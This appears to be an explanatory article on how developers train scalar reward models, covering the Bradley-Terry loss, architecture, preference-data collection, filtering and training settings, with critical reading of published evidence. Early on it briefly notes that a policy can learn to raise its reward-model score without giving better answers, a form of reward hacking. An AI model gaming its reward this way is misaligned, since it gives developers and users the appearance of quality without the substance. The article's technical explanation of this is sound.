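# How public post-training recipes train reward models, and how far their claims can be trusted

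## What is a reward model, and which public documents describe how one is trained?

A reward model scores the quality of an answer to a prompt. Developers of large language models use one as a stand-in for human opinion during training. They ask people to compare a limited number of answers, fit the reward model to those comparisons, and then use it to score the far larger number of answers that the language model generates. This language model, which learns from the scores, is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the rule that picks an agent's next action.

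Most reward models are language models with a slightly modified output end, so that they return a single number for a whole answer. These scalar reward models are the subject here. Generative reward models, which output their judgment as text, come later.

### From a pretrained model to a trained policy

A pretrained model has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge quantity of web text. It writes fluently but isn't much use as an assistant, because a likely continuation of a question on the web may be more questions. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic version, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT.

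The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. About 40 contractors wrote answers of the desired kind, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts. They then sampled four to nine answers, mostly from the fine-tuned model, to each of a further set of prompts and had the contractors rank them. A ranking of four answers contains six preference pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers used the rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model to predict which answer in a pair the contractors would prefer.

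In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy produces an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human looks at these answers. The reward model is only a proxy for human judgment, so a policy can learn to score higher without giving better answers. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy drifted away from the SFT model. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

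*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the standard process as SFT, followed by preference data, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, but recipes now include much more training around these steps. Nathan Lambert, in *Training Overview*, a chapter of his online book on post-training, describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an Amazon recipe with eight stages, the last of which is reinforcement learning against a learned reward model (the RLHF stage). Several of the earlier stages use verifiable rewards, such as unit tests, and need no learned judge.

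### The Bradley-Terry loss

A preference pair records which of two answers a person preferred, but not how good either was. People also disagree about which answer is better. The contractors who labelled the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a model that treated every label as certain would fit a lot of noise. Developers usually address both problems by modelling the probability that one answer is preferred to another.

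Bradley and Terry published the standard model in 1952, and the derivation below follows Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*. Suppose each answer $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $i$ to $j$ is $i$'s share of the total:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Strengths have to be positive, while a neural network naturally outputs any number, positive or negative. So write each strength as the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$:

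$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sketches another way to derive the sigmoid, starting from how an annotator chooses between two answers. Each answer has a true score, but the annotator perceives that score plus some random error and picks the answer that looks better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a particular lopsided bell curve), the probability of picking $i$ is exactly $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. One can use the model without believing that human error has this shape. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation", which seems about right.

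To turn the probability into something a computer can minimise, take a dataset of $N$ pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. If the labels are independent, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. The best reward model is the one that makes this product largest. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns the maximum into a minimum:

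$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's weights. This is the Bradley-Terry loss. It amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, which is how *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training. Variants of this loss add a margin or handle whole rankings at once.

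Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.8. The gap is 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2) \approx 0.7685$, so the model predicts that a judge would prefer the chosen answer about 77% of the time. The loss on this pair is $-\log 0.7685 \approx 0.263$, using the natural logarithm. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the model would have given that outcome a probability of only 0.23, and the loss would have been 1.463. Two equal scores give a loss of 0.693 whichever answer the annotator picks. Training pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. That probability is 0.23 in this example, and it is close to zero when the model already ranks a pair correctly with a wide gap.

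### Why raw scores have no natural zero

Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 12.0 and 10.8. The gap is still 1.2, so the prediction and the loss don't change. In general, $(r_i + c) - (r_j + c) = r_i - r_j$ for any constant $c$, so a reward model and a copy that scores everything 10 points higher have the same loss. Doubling the scores, however, widens the gap to 2.4 and raises the prediction to 0.92. The data therefore determine the size of a gap but not where zero lies on the scale.

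The loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would leave it unchanged. If a reward model is trained with this loss alone, a score of 5 for a poem and 3 for an answer to a coding question don't show that the poem is better.

Chang and colleagues provide a good illustration. They ran one reward model, the publicly released Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, over three public preference datasets and averaged the scores:

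| Dataset | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

The chosen answers in HH-RLHF score well below the rejected answers in HelpSteer3, but Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the datasets on these columns, for the reason just given. HH-RLHF's answers are short, and many may be bad, but this comparison is not good evidence of that. The gaps within a row are safer to interpret.

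Developers who need a zero point have to set it themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0 before reinforcement learning began. Some rules depend on the zero. In the Rufus-Air RLHF stage, for example, a penalty for excessive length lowers only positive scores, so which long answers are penalized depends partly on where the released reward model's zero falls.

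### The architecture of a scalar reward model

A transformer, the network design behind current language models, turns each input token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state and refines that list layer by layer. In an ordinary language model, a final layer converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, from which the model samples the next token. To build a scalar reward model, developers replace that layer with a linear layer that has a single output. The new layer multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant called the bias. The rest of the network starts with the language model's weights, which training normally adjusts too.

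The linear layer reads the hidden state at the last token of the answer, often a special end-of-text token. Each position can draw only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last position has access to the entire prompt and answer. The network also computes a hidden state at every other position, but the standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, discards the outputs there in both training and use. Because programs pad short answers to give all sequences in a batch the same length, the code has to find the last real token rather than the last padding token. Lambert's sample code does this by counting the real tokens in each sequence.

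The bias adds the same constant to every score, so it cancels in every pair and the Bradley-Terry loss has no gradient with respect to it. Preference data therefore can't set the bias, which leaves the scores without a fixed zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores by adjusting this bias.

The starting model varies. Ouyang and colleagues started from a 6-billion-parameter SFT model, partly because reward-model training at 175 billion parameters could be unstable. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, another developer's finished chat model. Both reward models have the same design.

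### Who writes about this, and what an ablation is

All of the above is public, and the loss takes about three lines of code. Anyone trying to reproduce a reward model also needs to know which pairs to use, how many, which model to start from, and how long to train. Those details are spread across a rather mixed set of documents.

Much of the detail comes from recipe reports, in which a model's developers describe how they post-trained it. *Nemotron-Cascade* is fairly detailed, and its section on the reward model gives the sources of the 82,000 preference pairs, the starting model and the main training settings. An open recipe also includes the data and code, so outsiders can rerun it. Tülu 3, from 2024, is the usual example, and Lambert calls it "fully open". Rufus-Air comes close to this, as Chang and colleagues built it on public data and open-source components. They complain that most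 recipes are still "reported thinly".

They used an existing Skywork reward model, though, instead of training one. The report accompanying the Skywork-Reward-V2 release describes how that model was trained. Such reports focus on the reward model itself, while a recipe report may give it only a page or a paragraph.

Practitioners' books and courses collect what people in the field do and pass it on as advice. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is a free book with an accompanying codebase and, since March 2026, a lecture course. The code includes small training scripts for reward models, which he presents as learning exercises, not tuned recipes. His advice comes from experience, but he is also the first author of Tülu 3, so it isn't an independent check on the open recipes.

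Controlled studies instead aim to compare reward models, or ways of training them, under the same conditions. RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., 2025), which Lambert lists among the newer benchmarks, is an example that focuses on testing. It uses the same items for every reward model, and on most of them the model must pick the one correct answer from four.

In an ablation, researchers change or remove one choice and hold everything else fixed, which isolates the effect of that choice. Chang and colleagues compare their finished model with GLM-4.5-Air, which other developers post-trained from the same base model. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, their model scores 76.9 and GLM-4.5-Air scores 33.6. That is decent evidence for the recipe as a whole, but it can't show which of the many choices in the eight stages caused the difference, or whether some of them did harm.

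*Nemotron-Cascade* includes an ablation that shows how much the starting model mattered. On RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, reward models built on Qwen2.5-Instruct scored 91.98 at 7 billion parameters, 93.22 at 14 billion, 93.56 at 32 billion and 95.15 at 72 billion. The paper also reports that one pass over the data worked better than longer training, but it gives no figures for this, so readers have to take it on trust.

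Even the ablation is limited, because it gives only one score per starting model, with no repeat runs under other seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on different groups of labellers with three seeds, and reported accuracy to within ±0.4 points at predicting the preferences of labellers in the training data and ±0.9 points for labellers held out of it. They used a different measure and different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the difference of a third of a point between the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters could easily be chance, while the difference between those with 7 and 72 billion probably isn't.

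Reward model training may depend on choices that nobody has ablated. In *Lecture 2* of his 2026 course, Lambert discusses rejection sampling, which is about the simplest use of a reward model. It samples perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, scores them all, and fine-tunes the policy on the best. Llama 2 Chat and other well-known models used it, yet by his account there has been no fully open reproduction. He finds this confusing, and his "hunch" is that training a reward model has "some subtle tricks". *Rejection Sampling*, in the Manning print edition of his book, similarly describes the method as among the most widely used and least documented in the field, with no canonical implementation.

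The guess has some logic, since sampling answers and fine-tuning on them are both routine, which leaves the reward model as the most likely place for a reproduction to go wrong. But researchers may simply have lost interest once other methods looked more promising, and Lambert himself lists other open questions about rejection sampling, such as which prompts to use and where in the recipe to put it. Any tricks are more likely to be in the preference pairs than in the three-line loss.

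## Where do the preference pairs come from, and how are they cleaned?

Making a preference pair takes four steps: choosing a prompt, sampling at least two answers to it, labelling the better one, and deciding whether the result is good enough to keep. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (2024) uses nearly the same steps but filters before the human labelling, so that people only have to label a modest number of pairs. Developers tend to describe their prompts and annotators in some detail, but they publish much less on whether a particular choice improved the reward model.

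### Choosing the prompts

The easiest way to get realistic prompts is to collect them from users. Most of the InstructGPT prompts came from customers trying early versions of the model in OpenAI's web interface. Ouyang and colleagues dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took at most 200 from any one customer, and filtered out personal information. They also split the training and test data by customer, so no customer's prompts appeared in both. The first models had no users yet, so contractors invented tasks, some based on what people had written when they joined OpenAI's waiting list. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% of the reward model's prompts, and over 96% of the dataset was in English.

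Meta paid annotators to write prompts instead. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's chat models, describes annotators who wrote a prompt and then chose between two answers to it. They worked on helpfulness and safety separately, and for safety they were told to focus on adversarial prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that some annotators also wrote system prompts (standing instructions about things like tone, length or persona) and then talked to the model to see whether it kept following them.

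Developers without users or a large annotation budget can draw on public chat logs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *HelpSteer3-Preference* for 40,476 human-labelled comparisons that NVIDIA released for anyone to use. They took the coding and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered by April 2023. The general and science prompts came from WildChat-1M, a million conversations ending in April 2024. To avoid many near-identical requests, they sampled the ShareGPT prompts by language and the WildChat prompts by topic and complexity.

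The age of these logs is a weakness. Wang and colleagues suspect that the multilingual prompts are easier than the rest, because people using the weaker models of early 2023 may have kept their requests simple. Easy prompts make poor comparisons, since most models answer them about equally well. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* proposes selecting prompts that the SFT model answers poorly. This seems sensible, although it ties the data to one model's weaknesses.

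### Sampling the answers

Since the reward model will later score the policy's own answers, the safest training data would be on-policy, meaning answers from the model now being trained. For Llama 2-Chat, Meta showed annotators answers to each prompt from two variants of the model, sampled at varying temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). The labels arrived in weekly batches, and before each new round of tuning, Meta collected fresh comparisons of answers from the latest version of the model. According to *Llama 2*, a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it is never trained on answers like those from the latest version.

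Sometimes the model being trained isn't good enough to produce answers worth comparing. Llama 3's pretraining data was mostly English, so Meta branched off a separate model and continued its pretraining on a mix with 90% multilingual text. Meta used this model to collect annotations in other languages until the main pretraining run finished.

A public dataset can't be on-policy for everyone who downloads it. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from 17 models that were popular in August 2024 and had suitable licences, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4. Each prompt's two answers came from different models. None of the 17 is a Qwen model, yet the *Nemotron-Cascade* team used the resulting dataset in training a reward model for policies built on Qwen3.

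That team also generated pairs of its own. The difficulty with artificial pairs is that the obvious method produces bad ones. If developers take the good answer from a strong model and the bad one from a weak model, a reward model can tell them apart by polish alone and may learn little about content. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes a way to reverse this, inspired by an earlier dataset called OffsetBias:

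1. DeepSeek-V3 rewrites the original prompt so that it is slightly off topic. A question about freezing basil might become one about growing it.
2. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, answers the rewritten prompt.
3. A weaker model, the original DeepSeek-V3, answers the original prompt.
4. Both answers go under the original prompt, with the weaker model's answer as the chosen one.

The rejected answer is now the better written of the two, but it answers the wrong question. Nobody labels these pairs, because the label follows from how the team built them. The team did check the quality of the rewritten prompts, both by hand and with a language model as judge. It also tried asking strong models for subtly wrong answers and reports, without figures, that this didn't work. The report gives no count of the generated pairs. Of the 82,000 pairs in total, about 10,000 come from HelpSteer2 and 36,000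 from HelpSteer3, which leaves roughly 36,000. If all of those are artificial, they make up about 44% of the data, a large share for a component with no published ablation.

### An experiment on whose answers to use

A weak policy rarely writes excellent answers, so on-policy data contains few of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that a reward model most needs to be accurate on excellent answers, because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. A stronger model can supply as many excellent answers as needed, but a reward model trained only on comparisons between a strong model's answers may be bad at judging a weaker model's. They test this in an appendix.

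Zhang and colleagues sampled two answers to each of 5,000 medical questions, either both from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, or both from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. GPT-4.1 picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained scalar reward models on the pairs, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and making ten passes over the data. They trained the policy against each reward model with the same settings.

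GPT-4.1 compared the trained policy's answers to prompts held out from training with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model from the same family. The policy was also tested on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that scores answers against expert-curated criteria.

| Answers in the reward model's training pairs | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| (policy before any training) | 10.8% | 0.1721 |
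| On-policy | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Off-policy, from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

Replacing the policy's answers with better ones lowered both the win rate and the HealthBench score. Adding the better answers to the policy's own raised the win rate by 3.9 points and left the HealthBench score unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the results disagree because the reward model learned superficial features from the Gemini answers, which can mislead a language model judge but don't satisfy a list of medical criteria. This is quite plausible, because GPT-4.1 both labelled all the training pairs and judged the final comparison. Any feature it favours, whether a correct diagnosis or a particular layout, passes through the labels into the reward model and then the policy, and raises the policy's score in that comparison. More labels from GPT-4.1 could therefore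 raise the win rate simply by capturing its preferences more accurately, whereas HealthBench gives credit only for what is on its lists.

Part of the higher win rate could come from having more labels of any kind, because the mixed set seems to have been twice as large. The paper's discussion refers to 5,000 off-policy answers "in addition to the same number of on-policy responses". A reward model trained on 10,000 on-policy pairs would help to separate the effect of more labels from the effect of off-policy answers, but the experiment doesn't include one. HealthBench's questions also differ from those in the training set, so a real improvement on the training questions might not carry over to it.

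With 1,000 test prompts, the sampling error on a difference between two such win rates is around 2 points if the two are treated as independent, so a gain of 3.9 points is borderline. That estimate doesn't include variation between training runs, and the table gives only one run per condition. On HealthBench, the paper lists the same fine-tuned baseline at 0.2999 in its main results and 0.3094 in the appendix. This may be a typing error. If it reflects a repeat run or evaluation, the score can change by about 0.01 between repeats of the same setup. That is much larger than the gap of 0.0004 between the on-policy and mixed reward models, but less than half the drop for the off-policy one.

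GPT-4.1 was deliberately used as both labeller and judge. This removes any mismatch between the training and test preferences, so the win rate measures how faithfully each reward model passes on GPT-4.1's preferences. That is a fair thing to measure, but it doesn't show that doctors or patients would prefer the answers. It also flatters the recipe, because in practice the labeller and the eventual users have different preferences. The shared judge can't easily explain why the purely off-policy reward model did worse, because GPT-4.1 labelled the pairs for all three models. The loss from replacing on-policy answers is therefore the most believable result of the experiment, and the gain from adding off-policy answers is the least believable.

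Off-policy data can still work. Five thousand pairs is a small set, and Zhang and colleagues note that others have trained good reward models on up to 20 million off-policy samples. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports gains from RLHF with a reward model trained on only 82,000 pairs, largely or entirely off-policy. That model had 72 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, however, so it is unclear whether more data or a larger model makes up for the mismatch.

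### Labels from people

Human labelling is the oldest of the three main ways to build a preference set, and the labelling instructions differ a lot between reports. Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors for the ability to spot harmful output and for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, the contractors put helpfulness first in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The InstructGPT reward model therefore learned a slightly different standard from the one its developers cared about, as they acknowledge.

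The rankings in that dataset would give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many answers each ranking contained. But a large pair count can overstate how much information the dataset contains, because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from a prompt as one unit.

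Meta's annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons, one at a time. For each, they had to choose the better response and rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta added about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, more than two thirds of them from StackExchange, where the labels reflect votes on forum answers.

When annotators must choose between two bad answers, their choice shows only which is less bad. For conversations in which Llama 3 used tools such as a search engine, Meta had annotators compare two candidate messages and edit one if both had major problems. The chosen or edited message then became part of the conversation, so later comparisons didn't have to build on a mistake. Meta first fine-tuned the model on synthetic tool-use examples to reduce the amount of editing.

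*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their alignment data, finds no account in the follow-up work that matches Llama 2's description of how Meta used its preference data. That is a little harsh. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the tool-use annotation and reports that the system-prompt comparisons were used in reward modelling, among other stages, but it doesn't give the number of pairs for either.

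*HelpSteer3-Preference* describes its annotators in far more detail. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. The science annotators needed a relevant degree, the coding annotators had worked in software engineering, and the multilingual annotators were fluent in the language. Three to five people judged each pair independently. They either marked both answers as invalid or used a six-point scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They also explained their judgments in a sentence or two. They could search the web but couldn't use language models.

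The preference labels seem to depend on who managed the annotators. Scale AI handled the general, science and coding pairs, where judgments cluster around rating one response "better" than the other. Translated handled the multilingual pairs, where the combined judgments cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues can't tell whether the companies trained annotators differently or the multilingual prompts were just easier. *Llama 2* mentions a similar problem with example answers for SFT, where data from different vendors produced markedly different models.

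### Labels from models, and selection from public sets

A model can label pairs much more cheaply than people can. The Tülu 3 preference mix, with about 270,000 pairs, uses GPT-4o as the judge. UltraFeedback and Nectar, both from 2023, used GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues object that such a dataset can be no better than its labeller, and note that GPT-4 scores only 86.0% on RewardBench. This overstates the problem, because a reward model trained on enough pairs can average out random errors and become more accurate than its labels. It does learn systematic errors, such as GPT-4's known tendency to prefer its own answers or those of models trained to imitate it. The 86.0% figure is also doubtful, since in the same paper they dismiss RewardBench as out of date, partly because GPT-4 helped decide some of the benchmark's correct answers.

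They also argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI wouldn't still be hiring human specialists if models could do the job. That is reasonable, but the companies may want specialists for other kinds of annotation, and the people making the argument are releasing a human-labelled dataset. They know of no evidence on how well a model playing a specialist compares with a real one at giving preferences. OpenAI's terms of use can also restrict what companies do with labels from its models.

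The remaining option is to select pairs from published datasets instead of collecting new labels. Skywork's first preference set contains about 80,000 pairs chosen this way. Wang and colleagues name HelpSteer2, Magpie, OffsetBias and WildGuard among the sources of this set and a similar one, so the Skywork set mixes human and model labels. A developer can build such a set quickly, but it keeps the old prompts of every source and the habits of the labellers.

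*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines selection with relabelling on a much larger scale. Language models received the same annotation guideline as the human annotators, with small changes such as removing the passages on web search for models that couldn't browse. Each pair came with notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the question was, and what a good answer should contain. The prompt also included up to eight labelled examples retrieved from a trusted "gold" set. These give the model some guidance on how to apply the guideline to this kind of question, whereas a prompt that only asked for the better answer would leave it to use its own criteria.

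Skywork used many labellers, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several Llama and Qwen models. It later replaced the general chat models below 70 billion parameters with stronger open ones, such as Qwen3-235B-A22B and GPT-OSS-120B. Mixing labellers probably makes the data less dependent on one model's quirks than if GPT-4o had judged every pair. But different models may have judged two similar pairs, depending on when Skywork processed them. Rufus-Air uses a ready-made Skywork reward model, so it inherited both effects.

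*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward model from each of the two Skywork generations. The first averaged 73.1 and the second 84.1. The second gained most on following precise instructions, from 42.5 to 66.3, and only about 3 points on safety, where the first already scored 93.3. Since the model family and size are the same, the data is the most likely cause. But Skywork changed the amount of data, its sources and its labels between the two generations, and perhaps the training settings, so the scores can't show whether careful curation mattered more than volume. In a more controlled comparison, Malik and colleagues found that training on the Tülu and first-generation Skywork mixes together worked better than training on either alone.

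### Filtering out bad pairs

People disagree about close calls, and most filters try to remove the pairs where they do. Wang and colleagues set out their rules clearly enough to follow by hand. They discard a pair if anyone marked both answers as invalid. From the remaining judgments they keep the three that agree best, discard the pair if those three still differ by more than 2 points, and otherwise round the average to the nearest whole number. Here is what happens to three possible sets of judgments:

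| Three closest judgments | Largest difference | Rounded average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, +1 | 1 | +2 | The second answer becomes the chosen one |
| +1, +1, −1 | 2 | 0 | A tie, released but not used for reward models |
| +2, +1, −1 | 3 | none | Discarded |

A two-to-one majority isn't enough when the preferences are slight. *Nemotron-Cascade* likewise drops ties, which reduces HelpSteer3 from about 40,000 pairs to 36,000. The multilingual judgments cluster around a tie, so this step probably removes a disproportionate share of the multilingual pairs and changes the dataset's balance as well as its quality.

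After Wang and colleagues threw out outlying judgments and the most disputed pairs, the annotators' agreement reached 0.890 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They give this filtering as one reason for the high figure. The figure shows that the filter worked as intended, not how often people agree about answers, and it isn't comparable to the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors.

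*Llama 2* offers indirect support for dropping close calls. Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they had rated it significantly better, 67.5% when better, 60.9% when slightly better, and 54.7% when negligibly better or unsure. The last figure is barely above chance, so those labels contain little that the model could learn. Including them may harm the model, only waste computation, or usefully teach the model to give similar scores to similar answers. Only training with and without them would show which.

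Meta's own filter served more to set what the reward model should value than to remove noise. It removed every safety pair in which annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, on the grounds that people will generally prefer safer answers. In only 18% of the remaining pairs was the chosen answer safe and the rejected one unsafe. Both answers were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%.

The strictest filter in these reports applies to written comments. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with written feedback from annotators for a companion HelpSteer3 dataset. They used DeepSeek-V3-0324 to turn each paragraph of feedback into short yes-or-no judgments, such as "code readability: no", and to quote the words that supported each one. They removed judgments whose quotation didn't match the feedback (2.2%) and those marked as only partly fulfilled (13.8%). They then kept a judgment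 only if each of the other annotators had raised something similar, which they tested by comparing numerical representations of the phrases. About 100,000 of the 1.2 million judgments remained.

The researchers accept that this discards many correct judgments, which seems reasonable given how many they started with. Three volunteers checked 126 of the results, and the majority agreed with 88.9% of them, judging about one in nine wrong. The volunteers agreed with each other only moderately. The researchers set the similarity threshold at 0.8 after spot-checking whether 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 gave sensible matches. This tested the phrase matching, but not how the threshold affects the finished reward model.

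The published evidence for the mixing proportions in *Llama 2* is similarly limited. Meta trained its helpfulness reward model on all of its own helpfulness data plus an equal amount drawn from its safety data and the public sets. It trained the safety model on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data, and found the helpfulness data especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe. It kept the public data because it saw no harm from it and hoped the variety would make the reward model harder to exploit. The report attributes the proportions to "extensive experimentation" but doesn't give the accuracy of the mixtures Meta rejected, so developers who copy the proportions can't tell how much they matter.

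## How are scalar reward models trained: which starting model, which loss, how many epochs?

Training a scalar reward model takes little time once the pairs are ready. The developer chooses a starting language model, a loss to minimise, and settings that control how far training moves the weights. These settings are the number of epochs (full passes over the data), the learning rate (which scales each weight update), and the batch size (the amount of data used for each update).

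### Reported settings

InstructGPT and Llama 2 set the pattern for most later work. Both used a slightly modified Bradley-Terry loss, and Malik and colleagues list both among the projects that trained for one epoch. The table gives the settings of reward models from 2025 and 2026, all of which used the unmodified loss. A blank cell means the model's report doesn't give the setting.

| Source | Starting model | Training pairs | Epochs | Learning rate | Batch size |
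|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 82,000 | 1 | 2e-6 | 256 |
| Wang and colleagues, baseline in *RLBFF* | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (implied) | about 36,000 | 1 | 1e-6 | 128 answers |
| *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, baselines | Qwen3 from 0.6B to 32B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | about 72,000 | 1 | 1e-5 | 32 up to 8B, 16 above |
| Malik and colleagues, sweep | Tülu 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, 7B to 70B | 80,000 to 350,000 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1e-6, 3e-6 or 2e-5 | |

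Models with a "1" in the epochs column received very different amounts of training, so "train for one epoch" is an incomplete recipe. If the 256 in the first row counts pairs, NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter model received about 320 updates. The smaller baselines in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, a Meta research paper from April 2026, received about 2,250 updates at five times the learning rate. The higher learning rate is partly expected, because small models usually tolerate one.

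The *RLBFF* baseline may have trained for less than one full epoch. Wang and colleagues in effect treated one epoch as an upper limit. They saved a checkpoint every 50 updates and list the one at update 350 as the best. Each batch of 128 answers holds 64 pairs, so by then the model had seen about 22,400 pairs, or roughly 62% of the data.

### The starting model

There are two decent reasons to start a reward model from a post-trained checkpoint, meaning an SFT or instruct model (a finished chat model). Such a model has already trained on far more prompts followed by an assistant's replies than a pretrained model has, and this is the kind of text a reward model has to process. The answers the reward model will score also tend to come from a similar chat model. RewardBench 2 tested whether starting from a post-trained checkpoint helps.

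Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, varying the starting model, the data, the learning rate and the number of epochs. They did most of the tuning on the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and tried fewer settings elsewhere, so the runs don't form a full grid. The scores below are averages over RewardBench 2's six domains, and each comes from the best run for that combination of starting model and data. "DPO" is direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

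| Starting model | Tülu pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | | | 64.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | | | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
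| Tülu 3 70B after SFT | 66.2 | | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | | | 76.1 |

Chance alone can apparently move a reward model's score by about a point, which matters when interpreting the smaller differences. The paper lists two pairs of repeat runs, each pair sharing the same starting model, data, learning rate and number of epochs. One pair scored 60.0 and 59.1, and the other scored 72.9 and 71.9.

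Reward models trained from post-trained checkpoints all scored at least 3.3 points higher than the one trained from the pretrained model. The difference between Tülu 3's stages is within the noise, so it hardly matters which of them a developer picks. Who did the post-training matters more: the Tülu models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained model, but reward models built on Meta's version scored at least 3.8 points higher with the same training pairs. The comparison if anything favors Tülu, because the Tülu SFT model got most of the tuning and more attempts tend to produce a higher best score.

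Particular strengths and weaknesses also carry over from the starting model to the reward model. Qwen's instruct models are good at mathematics, and a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter version scored 71.6 on the maths questions, above both 70-billion-parameter reward models. A reward model built on Tülu's DPO stage scored 86.0 on safety, down from 89.8 for one built on the SFT stage, and Malik and colleagues report a matching change in the chat models themselves.

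The starting model also affects which chat models' answers a reward model favors. In a separate test, the same team scored answers from eight chat models to 977 prompts. Because raw scores aren't comparable between reward models, they compared the rank that each reward model gave to each chat model's answers. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Qwen and Tülu. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when they separated the reward models by training data. This is a good reason to be careful when using a reward model from one family to compare answers from several families.

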